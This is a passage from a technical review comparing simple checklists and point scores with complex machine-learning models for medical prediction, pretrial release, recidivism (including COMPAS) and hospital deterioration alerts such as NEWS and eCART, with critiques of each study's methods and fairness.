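An integer-programming solver can also show how close its answer is to the best possible one. It splits the possible checklists into groups, works out a minimum number of mistakes for each group, and discards any group that cannot beat the best list found so far. If it runs out of time, it returns that list together with a floor, a number of mistakes that no allowed list can go below. The optimality gap compares the two:

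optimality gap = 1 − floor / mistakes of the best list found

On the heart data, the best list found had a training error of 13.6% and a gap of 54.5%, so no allowed list could have a training error below 13.6% × 0.455, or 6.2%. A better list, if one exists, would have an error between those two figures. A gap of zero proves that no allowed list does better on the training data. If the list still isn't good enough, the developer knows to relax the limits on the list or try another kind of model.

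Zhang and colleagues let the solver run for up to an hour per problem. Only the ADHD list reached a gap of zero. The other six gaps ranged from 54.5% to 83.2%, so on most tasks nobody knows whether the published list is the best one. The error floors are probably far too optimistic. For deaths after cardiogenic shock (a failure of the heart to pump enough blood), the floor is 3.8%, while logistic regression with all the inputs got 20.6% of its own training cases wrong. It would be very surprising if eight unweighted items could achieve about a fifth of that error rate. But a somewhat better checklist could well exist, in which case the comparison understates what checklists can do.

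### A cap on misses

The program can also minimise false alarms under a hard limit on misses. Gharib, Zoppi and Bondavalli want something close to this for safety systems, but here the limit holds only on the training data. With a 5% limit, an eight-question checklist for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) missed 4.7% of training cases and 6.3% of test cases. With a 20% limit, a checklist for deaths among kidney patients missed 20.0% in the training data and 22.2% in the test data.

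These averages don't show how much results differed between groups. The kidney checklist missed 62.5% of the deaths among Black men in the test set. Adding limits for each combination of sex and race reduced that to 37.5%, but the miss rate among Black women rose from 25.0% to 50.0%. The test set had only about 340 patients, so a few people could account for changes this large. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that a cap met in training will hold on new data.

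### Results on the seven tasks

Zhang and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, fitting each method on four fifths of the data, testing it on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until every fifth had served as the test set. They also copied cases from the smaller group until both groups were the same size. With equal groups, the error rate is the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, so BA is close to one minus the error rate. The last two columns below, calculated from this relation, give the head-to-head difference, which is positive when the complex model does better.

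| Task (patients) | Checklist error, % | Regression error, % | XGBoost error, % | BA difference, regression | BA difference, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD (594) | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | −0.006 | −0.011 |
| Death after cardiogenic shock (8,815) | 22.6 | 21.6 | 26.3 | +0.010 | −0.037 |
| Death of kidney patients on continuous dialysis (1,722) | 33.8 | 30.9 | 25.3 | +0.029 | +0.085 |
| Death in hospital after 48 hours in intensive care (21,139) | 29.2 | 25.0 | 28.0 | +0.042 | +0.012 |
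| PTSD (873) | 8.7 | 8.0 | 4.6 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Readmission within 30 days (9,766) | 33.9 | 33.0 | 36.6 | +0.009 | −0.027 |
| Heart disease (303) | 16.7 | 17.6 | 17.6 | −0.009 | −0.009 |

XGBoost does worse than the checklist on four of the seven tasks. Averaged over all seven, regression scores 0.012 higher than the checklist and XGBoost 0.008 higher. The better of the two models beats the checklist by more than 0.02 for kidney patients, intensive-care deaths and PTSD. Using the test results to choose the better model for each task slightly overstates the complex models' advantage.

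The differences are more reliable where the error ranges across the five folds don't overlap. For kidney patients, XGBoost's worst fold had an error of 28.7% and the checklist's best fold 31.2%. For intensive-care deaths, regression's worst fold (26.4%) also beat the checklist's best (29.0%). The PTSD ranges barely overlap. But on shock and readmission, the ranges for regression and the checklist overlap heavily. The checklist's win on heart disease amounts to about three cases out of 330, and regression's error on that task ranged from 10.6% to 27.3% across folds.

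A difference of 0.042 is large enough to matter on a ward. About 13% of the intensive-care patients died, so if regression improved sensitivity and specificity equally, it would correctly predict five or six more deaths and raise about 36 fewer false alarms among 1,000 such patients. The published error rates don't show how much of the gain came from each.

For readmission, by contrast, the classifiers perform almost equally but all are weak, so matching regression is little reason to recommend the checklist. The three-of-six checklist described earlier gets a third of the equalised cases wrong. At the real readmission rate of 14.3%, only about a quarter of its flags would be correct, again assuming equal sensitivity and specificity.

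The readmission list also differs between the main text and the appendix. In the main text it gives a point for substance abuse in the past month, while in the appendix it gives the point for the absence of substance abuse, with the same error rates. One of them is presumably a misprint. The error would change the decision for some patients, but anyone who compares the two lists can see it.

### Questionnaire labels and copied patients

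The PTSD result is weak evidence about predicting illness, because the label is calculated from the same 20 answers that the models receive. A patient counts as positive after answering "moderately" or worse to at least one question in each of two groups and at least two in each of two others. Anyone with all 20 answers could apply that rule without error. XGBoost had all 20 and the checklist could use only eight, so XGBoost's lead mostly measures how well eight answers can reproduce a known rule that uses 20. That is useful for shortening a questionnaire, which was the researchers' purpose.

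The ADHD result looks suspicious for a similar reason. Zhang and colleagues describe the label as clinical ADHD status, but a checklist of five survey answers reproduces it with 99.5% accuracy. The label also marks 46.8% of the patients as having ADHD, although they were emergency patients who had been through a traumatic event, not people referred for ADHD. The label probably also came from questionnaire answers. Without these two tasks, a complex model wins by more than two points on two of the remaining five.

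Copying cases to equalise the groups may have inflated XGBoost's scores. On the shock, intensive-care and readmission data, only about one patient in seven had the outcome, so each of those patients appears about six times. The researchers equalised whole datasets, as the reported sample sizes show, but don't state whether they did so before splitting the data into folds. If they did, copies of the same patient could be in both the training and the test data, and XGBoost could score well by memorising them.

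XGBoost's error rates suggest that copies of the same death did not end up in both training and test folds. On the shock data, it got 6.4% of training cases and 26.3% of test cases wrong. If six copies of each death had been scattered over five folds, nearly every death in a test fold would also have had a copy in training. A training error of 6.4% means the model missed at most 12.8% of the deaths it had seen. If it did about as well on their copies in the test fold, a test error of 26.3% would require false alarms for roughly 40% of survivors, which is implausible for such a flexible model. The same calculation for intensive-care deaths gives 47%.

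The copying may have hurt XGBoost, since memorising six copies of one death doesn't help it predict the outcome for a new patient. XGBoost trails regression by three points or more on the three tasks with heavy copying and on no others. The researchers tuned only its tree depth and left its other settings at their defaults. They also gave both complex models yes-or-no inputs instead of the original measurements, so XGBoost couldn't learn its own cut-offs. A more careful fit might well have put it ahead on shock and readmission. The kidney result is more secure, because equalising that dataset added only 38 copies to 1,722 patients, far too few to explain a lead of 8.5 points.

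Regression is therefore the more informative comparison on the three large hospital datasets. It outperforms the checklist by about one point on two of them and by four points on the third.

### Items proposed by a language model

Zhang's program can choose only among the items it receives. AgentScore, the language-model system that Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues built, can also propose new ones, such as ratios and changes over time. The language model sees variable names and summary statistics but no patient records. An item passes the screening only if its own AUC is at least 0.60. The final list, which has at most six items, is the one with the best AUC on validation patients.

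One of its lists predicts which intensive-care patients will need drugs to raise their blood pressure. It flags a patient when two of four items apply: mechanical ventilation, a heart rate at least 1.5 times the mean blood pressure, high blood urea, and a white-cell count in the top quarter. Someone would otherwise have had to think of the heart-rate ratio and prepare it in advance.

The table gives AUCs on held-out patients for eight tasks, ordered by how common the outcome is. The decision tree is at most four splits deep.

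| Task | Outcome rate, % | AgentScore | Zhang and colleagues' checklist | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, heart failure | 5.0 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Death, atrial fibrillation | 5.4 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Need for blood-pressure drugs | 10.7 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Acute kidney injury | 13.4 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Intensive-care stay over 3 days | 25.3 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
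| Stay over 5 days, chronic lung disease | 42.0 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Stay over 5 days, lung cancer | 44.6 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Stay over 7 days, pneumonia | 46.2 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Mean | | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

On average, AgentScore's short lists come within 0.02 of the more flexible models, and they beat logistic regression on four tasks. The comparison leaves out boosted trees, so it doesn't test the lists against a strong learned composite.

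AgentScore's lead over the older checklists is harder to interpret. The integer program wins on the three tasks where the outcome is most common and loses on the other five. By default it minimises the number of mistakes, which favours lists that flag almost nobody when only 5% of patients die. Zhang's team avoided this by equalising the groups. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues describe running the official code with a six-item limit, but do not mention equalising the groups or changing the penalty for misses. Some of AgentScore's lead may therefore come from a better objective rather than better items.

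An experiment in the same paper supports this. When the integer program chose from AgentScore's pool of items, its mean AUC rose only from 0.62 to 0.65. On the blood-pressure task it scored 0.50, no better than chance, although every item in the pool had passed the 0.60 test by itself. FasterRisk, a method for fitting small point scores, went from 0.68 to 0.69 with AgentScore's items. The items seem to help a little, but the way AgentScore assembles them appears to account for more of the difference.

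The paper reports a mean lead of 0.086 over the older checklists (95% interval 0.052 to 0.120). That interval was calculated as if the 40 test folds were separate observations, but they come from only eight tasks. Treating each task as one observation gives an interval of roughly −0.01 to +0.18.

### Tests in other hospitals and another country

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also tested checklists on patients from another hospital or country. To predict deaths in intensive care, they fitted AgentScore in one hospital and tested it in another, where it had a higher AUC than SOFA and SAPS-I, two established severity scores. To predict deaths from cystic fibrosis, they fitted it on British patients and tested it on Canadian patients. In the Canadian patients, it beat both the usual criteria for lung transplant referral and a simple cut-off on lung function.

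The older checklist method gives mixed results on the same two tasks. In intensive care it scored 0.759 to AgentScore's 0.738, even though only 14% of patients died, so it doesn't always fail when outcomes are rare. On cystic fibrosis it scored 0.454, which is worse than chance, while AgentScore scored 0.601, which is still weak. The two registries also differ greatly in recorded deaths (4.9% of the British patients and 32.0% of the Canadian ones), and the researchers used different follow-up periods for them.

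Allowing more items raised AgentScore's AUC on every task where the researchers varied the limit, but on many tasks the AUC leveled off after four or five items. Established clinical scores are about that long, with a median of five items in the paper's survey. Where a six-item list trails regression, as it does for the lung-disease and lung-cancer stays, adding a seventh or eighth item of the same kind would probably not close the gap.

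## A two-item score against a 64-feature random forest in pretrial release

Bail decisions in American courts are harder to study than the seven medical tasks, where researchers could look up every patient's outcome. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, no one can learn whether that defendant would have come back to court. In *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020) had to estimate those missing outcomes to compare a two-item score with a random forest that used 64 inputs. (A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data.) On their estimates, the two performed almost identically.

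### Release or bail

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant on a promise to return, known as release on recognizance, or to set bail. Many defendants can't afford bail and wait for trial in jail, while others pay a bondsman a large fee. In the jurisdiction Jung and colleagues studied, the only legally relevant risk is that the defendant will fail to appear in court, although judges may in practice also consider public safety. Setting bail therefore counts as flagging a case, and a case is unsafe if the defendant would miss a court date after being released.

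The data cover 165,000 cases of non-violent offences that a large urban prosecutor's office charged between 2010 and 2015. For each case, 49 features describe the charges and 15 describe the defendant. Judges released 69% of the defendants on recognizance, and 15% of those missed a court date. They set bail for the other 31%, of whom 45% later got out and 9% missed a court date. Overall, about 13% of defendants missed a court date.

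Jung and colleagues split the cases at random into three parts, built the score and the forest on one part, and evaluated them on the other two. Since both were built on the same cases, a gap in performance would reflect the forest's complexity and extra inputs.

### Points for age and missed court dates

The score is the sum of points for age and points for past failures to appear. The table gives the points in brackets and the totals in the cells.

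| Age | No missed court date (0) | One (2) | Two or more (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 (3) | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 21–30 (2) | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 31–50 (1) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 51 or over (0) | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Jung and colleagues focus on a threshold of 3.5, which releases anyone with three points or fewer. A 24-year-old who has missed one court date gets 2 + 2 = 4 points, so the judge would set bail. A 35-year-old with the same record gets 3 points and would be released. This threshold is equivalent to setting bail for people under 31 who have missed a court date and for people under 51 who have missed at least two, so a judge can apply it without adding up points.

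Among defendants whom judges released, about 20% of those with three points failed to appear. Under the odds used for net benefit, a court that releases people at 20% risk treats one missed court date as no worse than four needless bail orders. This assumes that bail guarantees an appearance, which it doesn't. A court with different priorities could choose another threshold, but totals from 0 to 6 allow only six that release some defendants and not others.

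### Select, regress and round

The method behind the score has three steps:

1. **Select.** Starting with no features, a program repeatedly adds the one that most improves a regression, measured by the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra terms. It stops at a number of features chosen in advance.
2. **Regress.** A lasso logistic regression, which shrinks weak coefficients and can set them to zero, finds the best weights for those features alone.
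3. **Round.** The program rescales the coefficients so that the largest is, say, 3 or −3, and rounds each one to the nearest whole number.

Suppose the largest coefficient is 1.2 and another is 0.7. The first becomes 3 points and the second becomes 3 × 0.7 / 1.2 = 1.75, which rounds to 2. A coefficient of 0.15 becomes 0.375, which rounds to zero, so that item drops off the list. In the bail data, rounding also merged the regression's separate terms for ages 21 to 25 and 26 to 30, because both rounded to 2 points.

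People made the final selection of features. The program initially selected five: age, missed court dates, type of charge, unstable housing and type of defence attorney. Unstable housing added 3 points, the same as two missed court dates, and the type of attorney could add 2 points or subtract 3. Jung and colleagues note that scoring housing may be statistically sound and still harm poorer defendants. After talking to experts in the prosecutor's office, they kept only age and missed court dates. Anyone who reads the five-item list can raise the same objection. The forest also had access to housing and attorney type, but its users would find it much harder to see how it used them.

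The method is simple enough to run with free software. The paper also tests it on 21 public data sets and gives a theorem about why such rough scores lose so little accuracy.

### 79% released instead of 69%

For every threshold of every method, Jung and colleagues plotted the share of defendants released against the estimated share who would fail to appear. This compares the methods at equal release rates, which a single accuracy figure would not do. The score's points lie almost exactly on the random forest's curve. The researchers also tested a lasso regression with all 64 features and describe the score's results as "comparable" to that model's, a slightly weaker claim than a near-exact match. When estimating the missing outcomes, they found that the lasso predicted non-appearance better than a forest, so the forest may not have been the strongest model to compare with the score.

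At the 3.5 threshold, the score would release 79% of defendants, and an estimated 13.0% of all defendants would fail to appear. The judges released 69%, and 13.3% of all defendants failed to appear. For every 1,000 defendants, the score would result in 100 fewer bail orders and about three fewer people missing court. For nearly all of the 23 judges with at least 1,000 cases, some statistical rule would have released more people than the judge did, with a lower estimated rate of non-appearance.

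The judges' inconsistency accounts for part of this. Some released more than 90% of defendants and others only about 50%. The judges also released young defendants with two or more missed court dates about as often as older defendants with only one, even though the young group was at much higher risk.

### Estimating outcomes that nobody saw

The 13.0% figure is partly a guess. If the score would release someone whom the judge held on bail, there is no record of what that person would have done after release. The judges' decisions therefore determined which entries are missing from the "truth" column in the earlier tables.

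To estimate the missing outcomes, Jung and colleagues fitted a lasso regression on the second part of the data, predicting non-appearance from all the features plus the defendant's race and the judge's decision. For each case in the third part, they used the real outcome if the judge's decision matched the score's recommendation. Otherwise, they used the model's prediction for the recommended action.

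The paper gives a made-up example with five defendants. The judge and the rule agree on three of them, one of whom missed court. The judge released the fourth, but the rule would have set bail, and the model estimates a 70% chance that this person would miss court under bail. The judge held the fifth, but the rule would have released them, and the model estimates a 30% chance that this person would miss court if released. The estimated share of defendants who would miss court under the rule is (1 + 0.7 + 0.3) / 5, or 40%.

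This works only if released and held defendants with the same recorded features are alike in every other way that affects whether they come to court. Statisticians call this assumption ignorability. It fails if judges act on something the data don't include. A judge might see that a defendant is hostile or confused, set bail for that reason and be right to do so. The model would then underestimate the risk that such defendants would miss court if released.

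Jung and colleagues checked the assumption by repeating the estimate separately for each judge's cases, since judges differ in whom they release. The estimated rate of non-appearance under the score stayed between about 12% and 14%, even for judges who had agreed with the score in nearly 80% of cases, where most outcomes were observed rather than estimated.

They also tested how much a hidden trait could change the estimates, adapting a method that Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin published in 1983. They assumed a yes-or-no trait, visible to the judge but missing from the data, that doubles a defendant's odds of release and either doubles or halves the odds of missing court. They varied the share of defendants with this trait from 10% to 90%, and the estimates typically moved by about half a percentage point. When they tripled the odds instead of doubling them, the estimates typically moved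 by about one point.

These shifts are small, but the score's lead over the judges in non-appearance is only 0.3 points. If the score's true rate were 14.0% instead of 13.0%, it would still spare 100 people in 1,000 a bail order, but about seven more people per 1,000 would miss court than under the judges. Many would accept that trade-off, but the score would no longer be better on both counts. Several hidden facts together could also shift the estimates further than one.

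### Why the tie is safer than the win over the judges

Missing outcomes affect the comparison between the score and the forest much less. If both methods would release a defendant whom the judge held, the same predicted outcome is used for both, and any error in it cancels out. Only defendants on whom the methods disagree can affect the gap between them.

Suppose the judges agree with the score in 70% of cases. Since the score releases 10 percentage points more defendants than the judges do, out of every 1,000 defendants it would release about 200 whom the judges held and set bail for about 100 whom they released. If the model understates the risk of those 200 people by five percentage points, the true rate of non-appearance under the score is one percentage point higher than estimated. The forest would also release many of the same 200 people, so its rate would rise by a similar amount and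 the two methods would stay close.

The tie could partly reflect which defendants the methods learned from, since both used only those whom judges had released. If judges released people on serious charges only when something unrecorded reassured them, serious charges would look less risky in the data than they are. The forest uses the charges and the two-item score doesn't, so this could hide some of the benefit of the forest's extra inputs. But the missing outcomes were filled in with predictions from a model that uses all 64 features, which probably favours the complex methods if it favours either. Chance matters less, because with about 55,000 cases in the final part of the data, sampling error on a rate near 13% is only about 0.3 percentage points either way.

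Nearly identical curves also don't mean that the two methods would release the same people.

### COMPAS against two features

A better-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), COMPAS has assessed more than a million offenders since 1998. Most of the debate relies on records from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica analysed in 2016. The records show whether each defendant was arrested again within two years, which is the outcome being predicted, so researchers don't have to fill in missing outcomes as Jung and colleagues did.

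Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, reported that a linear model with two features, age and number of prior convictions, performed about as well as COMPAS, which uses 137. In its account of the study, Chicago Booth puts the two-feature model slightly ahead. Dressel and Farid also found that people recruited online, most of them presumably with no training in criminal justice, predicted recidivism about as well as COMPAS.

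*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment on the same 1,000 defendants, whom Dressel and Farid had drawn at random from the 7,214 in the Broward data. It added a logistic regression fitted to the other 6,214, using the same facts the participants saw (age, sex, current charge and past offences). *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) compared COMPAS with a short list of if-then rules about age, sex and prior convictions. It used ten-fold cross-validation, so each test covered a tenth of the data.

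| Simple method | Its accuracy, % | COMPAS accuracy, % | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list | 66.5 | 66.0 | Angelino and colleagues |
| Logistic regression | 68 | 65 | Lin and colleagues |
| Online participants, told after each answer if they were right | 64 | 65 | Lin and colleagues |
| Online participants, not told | 62 | 65 | Lin and colleagues |

In the 1,000 cases, 48% of the defendants were arrested again, so plain accuracy is within a point or two of balanced accuracy (BA). COMPAS's BA is therefore about 0.03 (3 points) lower than the regression's. If the two methods disagreed on between a fifth and a third of the cases, the standard error of that difference would be 1.4 to 1.8 points, so chance could just barely explain the regression's lead. The rule list's lead of half a point is much smaller than the variation between folds, which had a standard deviation of almost two points.

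The simple methods also had the advantage of learning from other defendants in the same county, while the researchers used the COMPAS scores unchanged and, in the rule-list comparison, counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction of rearrest. These results show that COMPAS as sold didn't beat a short local rule in Broward County, but not that its questionnaire contains no extra information. Testing that would require fitting a flexible model to the answers themselves. Angelino and colleagues tried random forests, boosting and several other methods and found no significant difference in accuracy, but those models used the same kind of inputs as the rule lists.

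### Rule lists with a proof attached

A rule list works from the top down and stops at the first rule that applies. When Angelino and colleagues allowed only age and prior convictions, their program found the same list in all ten folds:

- If the defendant has more than three prior convictions, predict rearrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is under 25 and has two or three, predict rearrest.
- Otherwise, predict no rearrest.

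The accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS. Unlike Dressel and Farid's regression, the list can be applied without a calculator. It predicts rearrest for a 23-year-old with two prior convictions but not for a 30-year-old with three.

The program, called CORELS, minimises the training error plus a small penalty for each rule. It searches much like Zhang and colleagues' checklist program, but on these smaller problems it usually finds the best list within seconds and proves it is the best within about ten minutes. The proof covers only the training data and lists built from the clauses supplied to the program.

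Angelino and colleagues also applied the program to police stops in New York, to predict who was carrying a weapon. An earlier research team had reduced a 7,705-variable regression to a three-item score that gave 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for a suspicious bulge and 1 for sights or sounds of criminal activity. With a threshold of 2 or more, that score found less than 25% of the known weapons. With a threshold of 1, it found about as many as the best rule list, but officers would have had to frisk more than 30% of the people they stopped, compared with well under 25% for the list. These two simple methods differ more than COMPAS and its simple alternatives do, partly because the three-item score has so few possible thresholds.

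A short list does not remove racial disparities. ProPublica had criticised COMPAS for raising more false alarms about black defendants and missing more white defendants who went on to reoffend, and the rule lists showed nearly the same pattern. The rules use age and prior crimes directly, and black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had more prior crimes, 4.4 on average against 2.6 for white defendants. The list does make it easier to argue about whether those inputs are fair.

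Classifiers with similar overall accuracy can also disagree about many individual defendants. *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* (2017) compared COMPAS with a classifier that used only prior offences and found that they disagreed on 32% of the Broward cases, so the choice of tool determined the prediction for those defendants. If each classifier were right 65% of the time, that rate of disagreement would mean that both were wrong in about 19% of cases, and that each was right in another 16% where the other was wrong.

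### The replies, and what accuracy leaves out

Equivant, which makes COMPAS, treated the tie as good news. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) quotes a statement in which the company argued that the study confirmed that COMPAS reaches an AUC of 0.70, an increasingly accepted standard for such tools. COMPAS may meet that standard, but that doesn't explain why a court should collect 137 features if two predict as well.

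Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues give a better answer in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*. They point out that COMPAS collects many facts about circumstances that can change, such as drug use or employment, but relatively few of these enter its risk score. Comparing 137 features with two therefore exaggerates how much information the prediction uses. Probation officers can use the other answers to choose treatment and supervision, which no two-item rule could help with. This reasonably defends the questionnaire, but not the risk score. Their other main objection is that Dressel and Farid made the task easy for the human participants by showing them only relevant facts and telling them after each answer whether they were right.

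Lin and colleagues tested that objection and found a problem with using accuracy to judge how much extra information helps. When they switched the outcome to violent rearrest, which happened to 11% of the Broward defendants, COMPAS and the regression both reached 89% accuracy, but so would a rule that flags no one. Participants did worse, at 83% with feedback and 60% without.

They then analyzed data on a different tool, the LSI-R, which scores ten factors such as employment and substance use. One data set covered 311 people under correctional supervision and the other 1,954 people on probation. Adding the ten factors to a regression improved its AUC but barely changed its accuracy. Accuracy barely changed because hardly anyone's estimated risk exceeds 50% in these groups, where 29% and 9% of people reoffended, so the best yes-or-no guess is "no" for almost everybody, even with the extra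 factors.

The quality of a ranking matters if an agency has staff to supervise only the riskiest half of its caseload. Among the 1,954 people on probation, the half that the full regression ranked as riskiest included 80% of those who later went back to prison. The figure was 74% for the LSI-R's ranking and 58% for the participants' ranking. A short rule and a richer model could therefore tie on accuracy even when the richer model would be more useful. The researchers behind the earlier study have contested the new results, according to Scientific American.

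This criticism applies less to the Broward tie, because nearly half of the defendants were arrested again. Using more information also doesn't require a complicated formula, since the model that benefited from the ten factors was an ordinary logistic regression. The review *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice* found that logistic regression and random forests predict reoffending about equally well.

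### Arrests as a stand-in for crimes

All the Broward figures measure how well a tool predicts arrests, but many crimes never lead to an arrest. If police patrol one district more heavily than another, a model that uses people's home locations can predict arrests better without predicting crime any better. An extra input could therefore raise the complex model's measured accuracy while making it worse at identifying who is dangerous.

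*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this problem with 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. It trains simple and complex models on rearrests, then tests them against simulated offending, because actual offending isn't observed directly. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database*, published in 2025, fits linear models and a random forest to new convictions within three years, partly to avoid the biases in arrest data, but convictions still depend on whom the police catch and whom prosecutors charge. A missed court date is a cleaner outcome because the court records it, although the bail study had to estimate that outcome for many of the people it would have released.

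## Hand-calculated scores against machine-learning alerts for hospital patients getting worse

On a hospital ward, unlike in a bail court, researchers can score every patient in several ways and then look up what happened to them. But doctors and nurses treat the patients they are worried about, and the software's data includes records of that treatment. This is a particular problem for alerts about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

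### Adding up a NEWS total

The table below shows the points for the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which Britain's Royal College of Physicians publishes. The last column gives the scores for the elderly patient from the New South Wales ward, assuming that the patient is alert, has a temperature of 37.4°C and is breathing ordinary air.

| Observation | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | This patient |
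|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more | 26 (3) |
| Oxygen saturation, % | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less | 92 (2) |
| Extra oxygen | No | | Yes | | No (0) |
| Systolic pressure | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more | 104 (1) |
| Heart rate | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more | 118 (2) |
| Temperature, °C | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less | 37.4 (0) |
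| Alertness | Alert | | | Not fully alert | Alert (0) |

The total of 8 is in the high-risk band, although the patient met none of the state's emergency criteria.

The item for extra oxygen keeps treatment from hiding how sick the patient is. If the nurse gives oxygen and the saturation rises to 97%, the patient loses 2 points for saturation and gains 2 for oxygen, so the total stays at 8. An older hand-calculated score, the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), has no such item. NEWS2 adds a second saturation scale for some patients with chronic breathing problems. Because a clinician has to decide who needs that scale, Churpek and colleagues compared eCARTv5 with the original NEWS instead.

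### Three commercial rivals

eCARTv5, the boosted-tree model, relies heavily on the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic pressure of the past 24 hours. According to *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, none of the five other scores in that comparison uses either.

The Epic Deterioration Index comes with Epic's electronic records system, which covered 48% of American acute-care beds in 2022. It combines age, vital signs, laboratory results and nursing assessments into a score from 0 to 100. Epic has not published its study developing and validating the index. The Rothman Index also combines vital signs, laboratory results and nursing assessments, but lower scores mean sicker patients. Like MEWS, it does not account for whether a patient is receiving extra oxygen. By the time of the comparison, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the Rothman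 Index and eCARTv5 but not Epic's index.

### Six scores on 362,926 hospital stays

The comparison covered adults on medical and surgical wards at seven campuses of the Yale New Haven Health System between March 2019 and November 2023. The outcome was death on the ward or direct transfer to intensive care within 24 hours of a score. This happened in 16,693 stays, or 4.6%.

The researchers calculated the AUCs by repeatedly picking one random observation from each stay. eCART scored 0.895, NEWS2 0.831, NEWS 0.829, the Rothman Index 0.828, the Epic index 0.808 and MEWS 0.757. (The abstract lists 0.831 for NEWS, which is the NEWS2 figure in the results.) eCART scored highest on every campus, beating NEWS by 0.054 to 0.085. The Epic index scored lower than NEWS on every campus. The Rothman Index scored slightly higher than NEWS on three campuses, lower on three and the same on one.

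The researchers also compared the scores at two alert thresholds. For moderate risk, they set each score's threshold where its sensitivity was closest to that of a NEWS total of 5. The differences in balanced accuracy (BA) below are calculated from the published sensitivities and specificities.

| Score and moderate-risk threshold | Sensitivity, % | Specificity, % | Correct flags, % | BA minus NEWS | Median lead time, hours |
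|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS, 5 | 51.5 | 94.5 | 9.5 | – | 31 |
| eCART, 94 | 52.2 | 97.2 | 17.3 | +0.017 | 22 |
| NEWS2, 6 | 50.1 | 94.2 | 8.7 | −0.009 | 28 |
| Rothman Index, 41 | 51.2 | 92.3 | 6.9 | −0.013 | 20 |
| Epic index, 41 | 50.7 | 91.5 | 6.3 | −0.019 | 31 |
| MEWS, 3 | 43.7 | 94.6 | 8.2 | −0.039 | 26 |

For high risk, they matched each score's specificity to that of a NEWS total of 7.

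| Score and high-risk threshold | Sensitivity, % | Specificity, % | Correct flags, % | BA minus NEWS | Median lead time, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS, 7 | 31.5 | 98.5 | 19.1 | – | 8 |
| eCART, 97 | 42.5 | 98.4 | 23.3 | +0.055 | 11 |
| NEWS2, 8 | 30.5 | 98.2 | 15.8 | −0.007 | 6 |
| Rothman Index, 24 | 27.9 | 98.4 | 16.6 | −0.019 | 0 |
| MEWS, 4 | 27.6 | 98.5 | 16.9 | −0.020 | 5 |
| Epic index, 54 | 24.2 | 98.4 | 14.5 | −0.037 | 1 |

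eCART's gain of 0.017 at moderate risk looks trivial, but it halves the false alarms. Only about 1.1% of observations came before a deterioration, so BA treats one miss as equal to roughly 90 false alarms. In 10,000 observations, NEWS and eCART would each catch about 57 of the 110 that matter. NEWS would raise about 540 false alarms, eCART 280 and the Epic index 840. Net benefit with a lower price on misses would show a larger gap.

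The gain also depends on whether one counts observations or patients. At the moderate threshold, NEWS flagged 31.8% of all patients at least once and eCART flagged 20.3%, while each caught about 84% of those who deteriorated. When counted by patient, eCART leads NEWS in BA by 0.058 at moderate risk, more than three times the figure in the table, and by 0.053 at high risk. The Epic index trails NEWS by 0.021 at moderate risk and 0.052 at high risk, and the Rothman Index trails it by 0.014 and 0.072. Some of the Rothman Index's deficit at high risk arises because its threshold is stricter when applied to whole stays, where it flags 8.0% of patients and NEWS flags 14.2%.

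Fitting a formula to data isn't enough to beat NEWS. The researchers credit eCART's success partly to boosted trees, which can handle missing values and combinations of inputs. They also credit its dozens of extra inputs, especially trends. A patient with a chronically fast heartbeat scores NEWS points at every observation, even if nothing has changed. A model that includes the previous day's readings can learn to give that heartbeat less weight, which probably removes many false alarms.

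### What 11 hours of warning means

Lead time is the gap between a patient's first alert and the deterioration. The researchers counted every missed deterioration as zero hours of warning, so a short median lead time can reflect missed patients as well as late alerts. For high-risk alerts, the medians were 11 hours for eCART, 8 for NEWS and 1 for the Epic index. The Rothman Index caught only 47.5% of the patients who deteriorated, so its median had to be zero however early its successful alerts came.

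The median warning times include patients the tools missed, so they partly reflect differences in sensitivity. The Epic index caught 53.7% of deteriorating patients, and about 93% of its successful alerts came at least as early as its median. NEWS caught 67.3%, and about three quarters of its successful alerts came at least 8 hours ahead. The medians therefore don't show how much time staff have once an alert goes off.

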